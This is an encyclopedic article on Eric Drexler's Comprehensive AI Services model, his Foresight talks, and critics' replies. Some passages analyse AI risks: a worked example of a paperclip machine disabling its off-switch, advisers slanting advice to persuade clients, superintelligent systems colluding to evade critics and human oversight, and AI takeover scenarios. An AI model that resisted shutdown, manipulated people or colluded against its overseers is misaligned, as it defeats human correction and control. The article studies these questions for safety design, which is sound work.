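# Eric Drexler's Foresight Institute talks on Comprehensive AI Services

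## The recorded talks and the problem they address

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence that the American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed in the late 2010s. In this model, general AI is a growing range of services that perform tasks for users, and one of these services is developing new ones. Drexler offered it as an alternative to the more familiar idea of a superintelligence, a single machine that outthinks humanity and pursues a goal of its own. On 17 May 2019, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit Drexler had helped found, held an evening event in San Francisco for him, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, where Drexler presented his AI work.

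Drexler came to AI from nanotechnology. He published a first paper on molecular engineering in 1981, the popular book *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and in 1992 the technical book *Nanosystems*, which grew out of his doctorate at MIT. All three concern what he calls atomically precise manufacturing, in which arrays of tiny devices build things by steering reactive molecules together. In 2003, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's proposed molecular assemblers were physically impossible, and Drexler replied in print. He later moved to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that closed in 2024. By 2022 he had spent seven years there working on AI, according to a forum post about one of his talks, *Eric Drexler on Building a Molecular Systems Engineering Platform*. He is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research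 institute, where, as he writes in *About the Author*, he works on the geopolitical implications of advanced AI.

Drexler, Christine Peterson and James C. Bennett founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to support the development of nanotechnology. (The notes to its podcast episode *Eric Drexler* give 1987, but its *Vision Weekend* page announces a 40th anniversary in 2026, which fits 1986.) Its interests now include AI, neurotechnology, longevity and space. It holds annual conferences called Vision Weekends, as well as workshops and evening salons, and puts many of the talks online. It also makes grants. In a 2024 year-end appeal, Foresight Institute (2024) reported $1.5 million in AI safety grants for the year and invited proposals on topics including safe "multipolar" scenarios, in which many people, organisations and AI systems hold power and none dominates. Such scenarios were also the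 theme of the 2019 salon.

### One machine with one goal

The view Drexler argues against goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He also recognized that people would benefit only if the machine were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

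Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Drexler also worked, made a book-length case for this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). The reviewer in Metacast's *Book Review* credits him with a readable overview of what everyone in the field had been thinking up to then. In outline, the book's central scenario is that some project builds a machine good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improvement makes the next one easier, so the machine may pass from ordinary human ability to something far beyond it before any rival catches up. Its builders may have specified its final goal badly, and with such a lead it can act on that goal whether or not anybody else agrees.

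Bostrom argues that a badly specified goal is so dangerous for two reasons. The first is the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, so greater intelligence does not ensure better aims. The second is "instrumental convergence", the claim that very different final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and becoming more intelligent. The standard example is a machine that converts everything within reach into paperclips because its only goal is to make them.

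Behind this stands a piece of decision theory. A rational agent in the technical sense has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome o. For each available action a, the agent works out the expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a and the sum runs over all the outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest total.

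An invented example shows how a machine can have reason to preserve itself without being given a fear of death. Suppose that a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day, that its utility is the number of paperclips it will ever make, and that it could run for another 10,000 days. There is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off for good tomorrow, so its expected loss is a tenth of ten million, or one million paperclips. If disabling the switch would use up ten days' production, or 10,000 paperclips, the machine should disable it. Suppose instead that the machine's goal is a single day's batch of 1,000 paperclips and that it places no value on anything afterwards. The switch now threatens at most 100 paperclips, a hundredth of what the machine would lose by disabling it. The two machines may be equally intelligent, and they differ only in how far into the future their goals extend.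 Drexler's argument for services relies heavily on this difference.

In his technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls the feedback that Good described "quite general and plausible", and he thinks that AI which speeds up AI research could bring very fast progress. But he rejects the further assumption that the feedback must take place inside one system that rewrites itself and deals with the world as an agent. In his account, AI research is a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, writing training algorithms and building benchmarks, and none of them needs a machine that can do everything. The process might produce a self-transforming general agent, possibly a dangerous one, but it does not need such an agent as a part.

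Drexler also explains why the single agent seemed so natural. Theorists developed the utility-maximising agent as an idealised model of human decision makers, so anyone who starts from it is starting from a very abstract person. In their introduction to the transcript of his 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the editors add that people had little to extrapolate from except human thinking when they first discussed advanced AI, because existing systems were rudimentary.

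This diagnosis describes the central scenario of Bostrom's book more accurately than the book as a whole, which has one chapter on question-answering "oracles" and AI as a tool, and another on worlds in which many AIs compete. Still, most readers came away with the scenario of a lone self-improving agent. Jeff Ding's podcast ChinAI, which had Drexler on to discuss the report, described the conventional view of AI as an agent with unbounded capabilities across multiple domains.

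### Agents, AGI and services

An **agent** is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. A driverless taxi, for example, decides throughout the trip when to brake, which lane to take and how to get round a parked lorry, all to reach the passenger's address.

**Artificial general intelligence**, or AGI, means AI that can do or learn roughly any intellectual task. People often picture it as a single system. It would be software with at least the breadth of a very able colleague who can do the accounts, explain algebra to a child, pick up some contract law, and learn whatever else a task requires.

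An **AI service** is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a user and delivers a result. Drexler's example is translation, in which the system receives a text, returns a translation, and is done. A translation system might benefit from knowing more history, chemistry and psychology than any human translator, since difficult passages can depend on any of these, but Drexler sees no reason why that knowledge should lead it to plan anything beyond the translation. He uses the word "service" whether the user is a person or another program. Programs routinely use other programs this way in software engineering.

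Agents and services overlap in Drexler's model. He treats the planning, perception and guidance inside a self-driving car as services to the rest of the car, and he says AI services can provide stable, task-focused agents. He disputes the idea that general intelligence has to take the form of one self-modifying agent.

### What Foresight recorded

Drexler's AI talk on record at Foresight took place at a salon on 17 May 2019. The paper-sharing company Academia.edu hosted the salon, which was part of Foresight's series on "Strengthening Civilization". In its invitation, Foresight said the three speakers would offer positive scenarios in which humans and artificial entities live together in a multipolar world, avoiding the risks of aligning "one generally intelligent singleton with human values". Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. Foresight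 also named the automation of AI research and comprehensive AI services as the most important considerations in Drexler's work at the time.

Foresight published the evening as two videos, *Decentralized Approaches to AI Presentations* and *Decentralized Approaches to AI Panel*, both with Drexler, Miller and Hanson. Allison Duettmann, now Foresight's chief executive, led the panel. Foresight used a different phrase, "Multipolar Approaches to AI", in the newsletter announcing the videos.

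Drexler's later Foresight talks return to nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *2022 Designing Molecular Machines Workshop* was a two-day meeting in San Francisco that brought together software and simulation specialists and people trying to build atomically precise structures. Drexler's talk there, *MSEP: What, Why, and How?*, introduced the Molecular Systems Engineering Platform, a project to combine existing open-source tools into one program for designing and simulating molecular machines. He said that complex designs had existed since 1992 but nobody had built them. He hoped that making design more like a game would draw many more people into the field. In a proposal posted by Foresight Institute, the team estimated that a first usable version would cost $200,000 to $300,000 and the full version $1 million a year, with work to begin on 1 August 2022.

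Two talks from 2024 followed this up. Foresight's year-end appeal mentioned unnamed workshops "with leaders like Eric Drexler", one of which can be identified from an earlier invitation. Foresight Institute (2024) invited readers to join Drexler in San Francisco on 4 October to unveil an engineering platform for molecular systems, with a workshop on a roadmap for nanotechnology over the next two days. Foresight's recordings from the combined event include Drexler's *Introduction to MSEP* (2024) and *Design by Top-Down Refinement* (2024).

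Drexler's talk *Advanced Nanotechnology @ Vision Weekend Europe 2024* (2024) is the one most likely to mislead someone looking for his views on AI, because it is about nanotechnology. He gave it in July 2024 at Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Europe 2024* (2024), held in a Renaissance palace in Bückeburg, Germany. The talk lasts about 14 minutes, and Foresight released it again as a podcast episode on 1 November. It covers AI as a means of speeding up molecular engineering, along with the control of matter at the atomic level and the consequences for the environment and for space exploration.

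| Date | Event | Title | Subject | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2019 | Salon at Academia.edu, San Francisco | Decentralized Approaches to AI: Presentations | AI in a multipolar world; Drexler, Miller and Hanson | Video |
| 17 May 2019 | Same salon | Decentralized Approaches to AI: Panel | Discussion among the three, with Duettmann | Video |
| 2022 | Designing Molecular Machines Workshop, San Francisco | MSEP: What, Why, and How? | Design software for molecular machines | Video |
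| 12–14 July 2024 | Vision Weekend Europe, Bückeburg | Advanced Nanotechnology | Nanotechnology, partly on AI as an aid to molecular engineering | Video and podcast, about 14 minutes |
| 4–6 October 2024 | Nanomachines Workshop & MSEP Launch, San Francisco | Introduction to MSEP | The design platform | Video |
| 4–6 October 2024 | Same event | Design by Top-Down Refinement | Design method for nanomachines | Video |

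The video list that Foresight Institute sent to its readers after the November 2019 Vision Weekend includes no talk by Drexler, although the event came less than a year after his report on AI services and would have been an obvious occasion for a second talk on the subject. The nineteen talks listed include Hanson's on job automation and Peter Eckersley's on priorities in AI risk. The advance notice, The Kurzweil Library's *Vision Weekend* (2019), does not name Drexler as a speaker either. It is less clear whether he gave a talk after 2024. The early list of confirmed speakers in Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend United Kingdom* (2026) does not include him, but such lists grow, and Foresight records so many talks that another one by Drexler from 2025 or 2026 could well exist.

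The salon videos have no published transcript, so the evidence used here for Drexler's argument comes from three texts written in the preceding months: the transcript of his 2018 talk at EA Global in London, a conference of the effective altruism movement; his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019); and the long technical report that followed. They are good evidence of his position at the time of the salon, since all three set out the same model within a year of it. They do not include his replies to Hanson and Miller or anything he conceded there.

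## 2018 to early 2019: the argument for AI services

For the Puerto Rico workshop, Drexler put his whole argument on one slide as a series of short questions and answers. He argued that AI systems come from research and development, that they perform tasks, and that in time they will be able to perform any task that people perform now. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI systems will take over those as well, and AI development will speed up. He concluded that this process leads to comprehensive AI services.

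The argument depends mostly on the step about research, which is hard to dispute. Anyone who expects AI to automate all human tasks must also expect it to automate AI research, which is a human task. In his London talk, Drexler recalled an objection from a senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who had told him that choosing hyperparameters would require human judgment. (Hyperparameters are the settings that engineers fix before training starts, such as how sharply a network adjusts after each mistake.) Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind then published a paper in which software chose the settings better than people did.

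His other example was the design of neural networks. A few years earlier, people had done this by hand. By 2018, researchers had used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, to produce software that assembled better networks than human designers could. Drexler admitted that this had not revolutionised the world. In the report, he adds that people still had to define the range of designs the software searched, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He thought even narrow automation could speed up the work a great deal by shortening the time between having an idea and testing it.

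He calls the resulting feedback **recursive technology improvement**, in which AI tools speed up the research that produces better AI tools, without any single system rewriting itself. For example, someone finds a better training method, other developers use it to retrain their tools, and the next method arrives sooner. The review *Drexler on AI Risk* points out that Drexler had made a similar change to his account of nanotechnology. He first described it in terms of machines that copy themselves. Later, after worries about runaway replication, he recommended factories in which no machine can copy itself but the factory's products can improve the next factory.

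Drexler therefore says that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI. If some systems in a collection can build new services on request, the collection can gain the ability to do tasks that no existing service can handle, much as a person with general intelligence can learn a new job. The collection is then comprehensive in the sense that AGI is general, even though each system does only one thing. Drexler told his London audience that he avoids the term AGI because people who use it mean an AGI agent.

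In the report, Drexler goes further and argues that anyone who says an AGI agent could provide services that CAIS could not either misunderstands the model or rejects it as unworkable. This is true, but only by definition, because a range of services that can do everything can also do whatever an agent can. His critics concentrated on whether anyone could build such a range and whether it would be as quick and cheap as a single system, which the definition does not settle.

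Drexler has a better argument about the order of events. In the usual story of a runaway AGI, the machine first becomes good at building AI and only later at everything else, including seizing power. Its developers therefore have an excellent AI developer before they have a dangerous system. They could use it for ordinary development tasks, one at a time and in the open, and Drexler sees no compelling reason to seal it in a box and let it rebuild itself.

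### A request for a new translator

The fullest worked case in the report is a system for engineering design. It runs from a conversation with the user, through automatic generation and testing of designs, to the release of a product. The same steps can produce a new AI service. Suppose that a publisher wants to translate German chemistry textbooks into Portuguese and no existing service does it well. (The request is invented, although Drexler does use chemistry textbooks to show how specialised skill can help a translator.)

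The publisher explains in ordinary language what she wants. A conversational service turns this into a rough description and returns questions about whether the translation should correct errors in the original and how much each page may cost. Another service converts her answers into a technical specification, with a measure of quality to maximise and limits to stay within.

Software then proposes candidate systems, tests them, scores them against the specification and varies the good ones. It can draw on a library of earlier work, so a candidate might combine a general translation network with a part trained on chemistry, which in turn benefits from another part trained on mathematics. Separate services look for faults in the leading candidates. The publisher and her advisers then choose from a shortlist that gives each candidate's costs and known weaknesses.

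They get a program that translates German text into Portuguese. If readers complain about the names of solvents, the complaints go back to the development services. Those services, not the translator itself, prepare and test a new version.

### Why services might be safer

Much of Drexler's confidence comes from the separation between developing a system and using it. He thinks the word "intelligence" obscures this separation. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, he would still be an expert. Software developers routinely separate development from use, and they can test a fixed version of a system before anyone relies on it.

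The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in his summary of Drexler's report, thought this missed the real worry. A system can learn or plan while in use, for instance if it can write to an external memory, and its developers then can't find out everything about its later behavior by testing the released version. Drexler's point holds for the translator but is much weaker for an assistant that works on one project for months and keeps notes.

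Drexler also relies on limits to each system's task and resources. A service has a bounded task, a deadline and a budget of computing power, so like the paperclip machine with a one-day goal, it has little to gain from resisting being switched off. He adds that stronger optimisation tightens these limits, because anything outside the task uses time and computation, and optimising for quality and efficiency tends to remove it. He is disagreeing with people who, as often happens, imagine that a more heavily optimised system will range more widely in search of ways to succeed. Shah compares this to designing vehicles, where engineers who optimise for speed get a racing car and those who optimise for carrying passengers get a bus, but neither get a vehicle that is good at everything.

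Drexler allows that a component might perform unknown tasks. He claims only that these tasks will not be both resource-intensive and irrelevant to the component's objectives. A component could still misbehave in ways that use few resources, or earn a high score by doing something nobody wanted.

A third safeguard is a model of human approval, a system that takes a description of an action and predicts what people would think of it, including whether they would care and whether they would agree with one another. It could learn from news, fiction, law, advice columns and contests in which people try to fool it. A planning service could consult it before proposing anything. Drexler recalled Shane Legg of DeepMind remarking that the standard disaster stories assume "superintelligence without common sense". Drexler thought developers were very unlikely to reach advanced AI without this kind of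 resource. However, such a model can only judge consequences that somebody has predicted, and Drexler concedes that the criteria for approval may be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

Advice needs separate treatment, because an adviser with no power to act can still manipulate the person who has it. Let V be the value of the outcome if the client follows the advice, V₀ the value if she ignores it, and q the probability that she follows it. An adviser optimised for results maximises

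q × V + (1 − q) × V₀.

Suppose an adviser offers a client a plan worth 100, and doing nothing is worth 40. An honest account that persuades her half the time scores 70 on average. A slanted account that persuades her nine times in ten scores 94, so optimisation favours slanting. Drexler proposes optimising instead for the plan's value given that the client accepts it. Both accounts then score 100, and the adviser gains nothing by slanting. Drexler acknowledges that if developers compete for customers, the most popular adviser may still be the most seductive one, whichever scoring rule would be wise.

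He argues that none of this requires people to slow research down. He says that taking part in the research can cause delays, but that people can set its objectives and monitor it from outside the loop. Basic research produces algorithms and tools that need not affect the world directly. An application such as a medical system needs close human guidance anyway, because without it the system will not do what its users want.

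### Forecast, advice and admitted dangers

Drexler called his framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" on the Puerto Rico slides. The descriptive part is that AI already develops through research and reaches users as services, that AI is automating more of this research, and that this pattern can continue up to superhuman ability. The prescriptive part is that developers should deliberately keep to this pattern. They should build systems from components with known tasks, keep development separate from use, have competing systems criticise one another's proposals, and write guidelines for good practice. Drexler thinks it is lucky that the two parts coincide, because developers are more likely to adopt safety measures that fit the direction their work is already taking.

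Drexler writes that so many people want AGI that somebody will probably build it "unless actively prevented", and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. A full range of services would make agents easier to build, since it would include the service of building them. But he claims that dangerous agents are unnecessary and would probably come late, when people already have powerful services to help contain them.

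In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, challenged the timing of Drexler's plan for containment. The plan depends on a period in which responsible people can use superhuman services to build defences before any superhuman agent exists. Dai asked why there would be such a period, since someone could assemble an agent out of services as soon as the services were good enough. Shah suggested that Drexler would expect such an agent to be not much more capable than the services themselves. Dai replied that it was then odd for the report to devote a long section to special defences against it. Shah's best guess at an answer was that existing training methods all produced systems with limited time horizons, and nobody knew how to make one that planned over the very long term. This is a reason to expect some delay, but it does not show that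 the delay would be long enough to build the defences.

Drexler worries more about people misusing AI than about AI rebelling. He told the London audience that an AI system trying to take over the world would have to overthrow the government of China on its first attempt, against surveillance and AI of unknown strength. He thought an intelligent system would not recommend the plan. He said that the growth of capabilities that people with bad aims could use was "what scares me". He mentioned AI-written propaganda that swings elections, a hacking system released on the world's computers, and an arms race that leads to war, possibly nuclear war. The report adds the risk of addictive or harmful services that people welcome anyway. It also leaves open whether many services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

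The China argument depends on the assumption that rivals are roughly equal. But a commenter on *Drexler on AI Risk* described a scenario in which the United States makes a breakthrough in computer hardware, keeps it secret, and becomes the only country able to run the best services.

### Would competition favour agents?

Even if services are safer, people may not stay with them. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems which only inform human decisions will lose to systems that act. Part of the case is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how far one can speed up a process by speeding up part of it. If people account for a fraction h of the time and the machine becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

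1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. When a human overseer takes up half the time, a machine ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of about 1.8, and no machine, however fast, can do better than 2. In high-frequency trading that would be ruinous, so firms take the human out.

Gwern also argues that agents are more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and what to try next will learn more efficiently. And because an agent can always decline to act, with enough experience it should at least match a tool and sometimes outperform it.

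Much of Gwern's objection doesn't apply to Drexler's proposal, because Drexler's services include agents. Gwern's examples of useful agency include the automated choice of hyperparameters and network designs, which are also Drexler's leading examples of the services model. Both writers expect AI to make such choices, so these examples can't settle whether one system must make all of them in pursuit of one lasting goal. An online reading group put Gwern's objection to Drexler in 2019. By one participant's account, he instead answered a question about central versus distributed processing and left the difference between tools and agents largely unaddressed.

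The economic argument is harder to answer, and Drexler grants part of it. Where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or trading, he expects people to hand control to machines. Strategy is different, he argues, because quality matters more than speed and a plan can provide for fast reactions in advance. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and the strategy still allows for an immediate counterstrike. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. In London he imagined a commander asking for plans that balance military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion differently, and then choosing among them, a choice senior people will want to keep.

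Amdahl's law supports Drexler here, up to a point. If a plan takes two years to carry out, a week of deliberation is about 1 per cent of the total time, and cutting it saves almost nothing. But if AI also shortens the two years to two months, the same week is more than a tenth of the total.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, gave the example of a chief executive. Once she can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends, or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep her. The separate systems then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

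Chess gives some idea of who is right. In "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, players for a time added a lot by choosing among moves the software suggested, which is essentially the role Drexler gives leaders. According to Gwern, this stopped working around 2007, when human mistakes decided more and more games. But chess players all agree on what counts as winning. Drexler's commander is deciding how many civilian deaths to accept, and he cannot settle that by calculating better. So Drexler's reply is convincing where people disagree about ends, and weak where one number, such as profit, measures success, as it unfortunately does in much of the economy.

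### Would one general learner do better?

Shah and Ngo also doubted that a collection of services could match the quality of a single system. Shah pointed to the recent history of deep learning. Engineers used to divide a problem such as image recognition into stages and design each stage by hand, but they later got better results by training one network "end to end", from raw input to final answer. He expected AI services to come first, because structured methods need less computing power, but he thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it.

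Ngo added that many tasks cannot be cleanly divided among services. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on his other knowledge. He could not see how to split that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. He also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in a system that picks up new tasks quickly, but such a system begins to resemble the AGI that people were worried about. He summarized the problem as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

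In London, Drexler answered that a general ability to learn does not amount to competence at everything. He thought general learning algorithms were quite plausible, but said someone still has to train them to do something. He saw organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots as many tasks, and asked what single reward could cover them all. He similarly told the reading group that a system good at counting leaves on a tree will not be good at steering a Mars rover, even if the same algorithm produced systems for both tasks. The participant who reported this could not find a crisp argument behind it. Drexler also considered end-to-end training consistent with his model, because it is another way to produce a service.

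The translation research Drexler cites in the report gives some support to both sides. Google had trained one network on twelve language pairs. It had 278 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), no more than a network for a single pair, and it came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair systems. That looks like Ngo's shared faculties. Google had also built a much larger network, with 137 billion parameters, in which different parts became highly specialised and only some of them worked on any given input. That looks more like Drexler's division of labour, although it took place inside one trained system.

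Drexler's argument requires people to know what task each part of a system performs, but the services themselves can be large and contain a lot of knowledge. Specialisation that a network develops on its own does not guarantee that people know this. Ngo pointed out that if such specialisation were enough, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service, even though the whole brain is an agent.

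The difficulty is greatest for whatever coordinates the other services. Drexler counts coordination as a service, and Ngo guessed that he would break it down into bounded services too. But a coordinator for large projects needs broad knowledge of the world, skill in planning, and enough time to carry out long plans, which are the qualities that make an agent worrying. Ngo thought the services model might describe the early steps towards AGI well but the most dangerous period badly. Within a few years, language models trained to predict the next word provided an unexpected answer to Drexler's question about a single reward for chemistry and Greek.

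## May 2019: the salon with Robin Hanson and Mark Miller

In May 2019, Foresight presented Drexler, Hanson and Miller as allies because all three hoped for a multipolar future with no single dominant AI to align. It also invited the audience to look for conflicts between their ideas, and there are several. Without a transcript of the evening, the best evidence of their positions is their own writing and the report of another Foresight meeting five weeks later, where Miller and Hanson led sessions.

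The builders of a machine that holds all the power must get its goals right the first time. A multipolar future is attractive because many systems share power, so the others can resist one that turns out badly. This works only if power stays spread out and the systems keep checking each other instead of joining forces against people.

### Programs that trade

Miller and Drexler had worked together on decentralised computing since the 1980s. In *The Agoric Open Systems Papers* (1988), they proposed running computer systems as markets. ("Agoric" comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting and market place.) The three papers deal mostly with ordinary software. They start from the problem that an operating system shares out memory and processor time by fixed rules, though its designer can't know which task will matter most to which user at a given moment. In an agoric system, the machine's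 owner charges programs for these resources, and the programs pass the cost on to whoever they serve, perhaps adding a royalty for their author.

The main paper, *Markets and Computation*, has a rule for when a program should store a result instead of working it out afresh for each request. Storing it pays if

rent per hour < requests per hour × cost of working it out again.

In an invented example, a mapping program has found the fastest route across a city. Storing the route in memory costs 3 cents an hour, finding it again costs 1 cent, and five customers an hour ask for it. Storage saves 2 cents an hour, so the program rents the memory. Then a film studio starts a large job and bids the rent up to 8 cents. Recomputing the route on request is now cheaper, so the mapping program gives up the memory and the studio gets it. No central authority has to decide whether the route or the film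 is more important. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, describes similar auctions for processor time.

Trade also requires protection against theft. In the papers, this protection comes from access rules known as capability security. A program can use another program in only three cases: its creator gave it that access at the start, a program that already had access passed it on, or it created the other program itself. If the mapping program hires a translation program to label its streets, it can pass on the street names and nothing else. A malicious translator could then mislabel the streets, but it could not reach the customers' payment details.

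Miller went on to design programming languages around this idea, but he has had less success in getting the world to adopt it. Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation* (2021) summarizes a 2021 seminar in which he described the world's software as "not just insecure, it's insecurable". He said that engineers have known how to build secure systems since the 1970s, but that markets reward only functionality. This is awkward for his proposal, which relies on markets that would need secure software, because existing markets don't pay for that security.

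Miller and Drexler expected small programs to group together into "firms" that run on internal commands, instead of trading over everything. The result would be "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". They borrowed a question from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work so well. Part of the answer is that every trade has overheads, such as negotiating, keeping accounts and finding out whom to trust. The papers leave the size of the islands to competition.

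### How large would the pieces be?

Three months before the salon, Hanson (2019) took up the question of size in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. He thought Drexler's services model grew out of the agoric papers, and he compared it with his own long-held doubt that a small AI project could suddenly overtake the world. He doubted this because innovation is rarely so "lumpy", meaning that single advances are rarely so large. Drexler's argument is about lumpy tasks, in which one system has to do a great many things together because splitting them up would be too inefficient. Both kinds of lumpiness matter, since slow, widely shared progress could still produce systems that are each broad enough to be dangerous.

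Hanson read Shah, Ngo and Drexler's other critics as predicting large lumps, which reminded him of Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would leave each industry with one dominant firm. Many people found that prediction plausible, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow so large. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its other decisions, or if a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise it does better to buy. Hanson saw no reason to disregard this experience when thinking about AI. He suggested that people who fear giant AI firms should first remove whatever already favours large firms, such as patent pools, fixed costs of complying with regulations, and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

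This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a single system must absorb everything, but it is weaker support for the claim that the pieces will be small enough to be safe. Firms stop growing partly because employees have their own interests and information gets lost on its way to the top. A company staffed by copies of one AI model might avoid much of this, and so might grow well past the size at which human firms become hard to run. A system could also do great harm without running the whole economy.

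Hanson also thought human-level AI was a century or more away (Bergal 2019, *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*). That estimate now looks too long, but his argument about lumps doesn't depend on it.

### Would the systems join forces?

Drexler describes a common objection that keeping AI systems small gives no protection if they act together. He says many researchers believe that multiple superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, so a world with many of them would be no safer than a world with one. The systems might all prefer a future without human interference and decide later how to divide the gains.

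Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish his answer. He published it as a section of the 2019 report and reissued it with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler 2025). He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is hardest among many actors with different histories and conflicting jobs, especially if one defector can spoil the plan. Developers can make collusion hard by having one system propose an answer and training others, on different data, to find fault with it. They can also tell each system only what its task requires, and use fixed versions that carry no memory from one problem to the next. Drexler adds that developers have practical reasons to do most of this anyway, since a varied set of critics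 also catches unintentional mistakes.

A group of critics is more likely to expose a deceptive answer if its members react independently. Suppose, for illustration, that ten critics examine such an answer and each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. If their reactions are independent, the chance that all ten fail to expose it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If they are copies that always react alike, the chance is 70 per cent.

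Critics doubt that real systems would vary enough. Language models learn from much the same text, and a large share of the systems in use may be copies of a few models. Such copies have little reason to betray one another. Companies also connect their systems to the internet, where limiting communication is hard. Drexler accepts that for some purposes developers should treat several copies as one source, and he wants the systems that criticize proposals to be different from the ones that make them.

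Other critics object that no arrangement of this kind would hold against systems much smarter than its designers. If twenty such systems would all gain by cooperating, each might work out how the others reason and cooperate with those it expects to do the same, perhaps without exchanging a message. People could not take part, because they could not predict the systems nearly as well. Drexler replies that anyone who rejects his approach has to show that collusion would defeat every arrangement, not just some. He is right that calling collusion inevitable is a very strong claim, but a developer has to rely on one particular arrangement and can't test it in advance against systems more capable than any that exist.

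Even if Drexler is right, his argument covers less than the multipolar future Foresight advertised. It concerns question-answering systems that a developer arranges and whose inputs the developer controls, and nobody arranges the world economy this way. The market in the 1988 papers also relies on reputation, which requires lasting identities and a record of past dealings. Drexler lists repeated dealings that others can observe among the conditions that make collusion easier.

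### Goals, rules and losers

The three men disagree about who or what should have goals. Drexler wants lasting goals to stay with people, while AI systems do bounded tasks. Miller wants to be ready in case this fails. With Duettmann and Christine Peterson, he was drafting a book on "Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation", later published as *Gaming the Future*. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the report on the June meeting by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, explains that CAIS treats AIs as services without agency, whereas Miller's model is meant to prepare for services becoming agents despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. Hanson often starts with agents. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", software emulations of particular human brains, which have human goals from the start.

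Drexler, Hanson and Miller also rely on different things to keep order. In Drexler's model, AI systems propose and criticise plans, and people choose. Hanson relies on law. In another of the 2021 seminars that Foresight Institute summarised, he pointed out that descendants always come to hold different values from their ancestors, and that societies keep the peace through norms and laws without shared values. Miller wants software to enforce as many of the rules as possible, because a well-designed computer system can make a theft impossible, while a court can only punish it afterwards. He and his co-authors think of civilisation as already a superintelligence, one that mostly serves people because it grows out of voluntary dealings, and they would bring AIs into it on the same terms.

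Miller considers a single dominant superintelligence the greatest danger. He later debated the subject for four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants an international treaty against building superintelligence. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Miller argued that such a ban would make a lone superintelligence more likely. He presumably worries that a project that broke the ban would have no rivals to restrain it.

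None of this settles what happens to people who cannot compete. In an agoric system, a program that nobody wants can't pay its rent and loses its place in memory. Miller and Drexler saw nothing wrong with that, since simple programs have no moral claim to freedom or dignity. People do have such a claim, but they can lose their place in a labour market just as easily. Voluntary trade benefits those who take part, at least as they see it, but it does nothing for a translator whose customers have all switched to a cheaper AI, even though nobody has used force against her or broken a contract.

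Hanson is the most open about this. Because anyone can copy an em cheaply, he expects competition to push wages down towards the cost of running one, which is too little for ordinary people to live on. People who own shares or land could do very well from the growth, but the rest would need help. His session at the June meeting discussed insurance against robots taking most jobs, in which insurers might hold shares in AI companies. The group worried that a local insurer might be unable to pay, and asked how to guarantee reinsurance worldwide. The insurance would also have to be in place before the jobs disappeared, and courts would have to keep enforcing the claims of people with little economic power left. Drexler hopes for growth so large that even a small share of it would make people rich.

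### Dividing a thousandfold gain

At the 2018 London conference where he presented AI services, Drexler also gave a talk called "Paretotopian Goal Alignment". Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. **Paretotopia** is Drexler's name for a future that nearly every party would judge much better than the present. He argued that AI could expand production so much that rivals would gain more from sharing than from fighting, and used a thousandfold increase in resources as his example.

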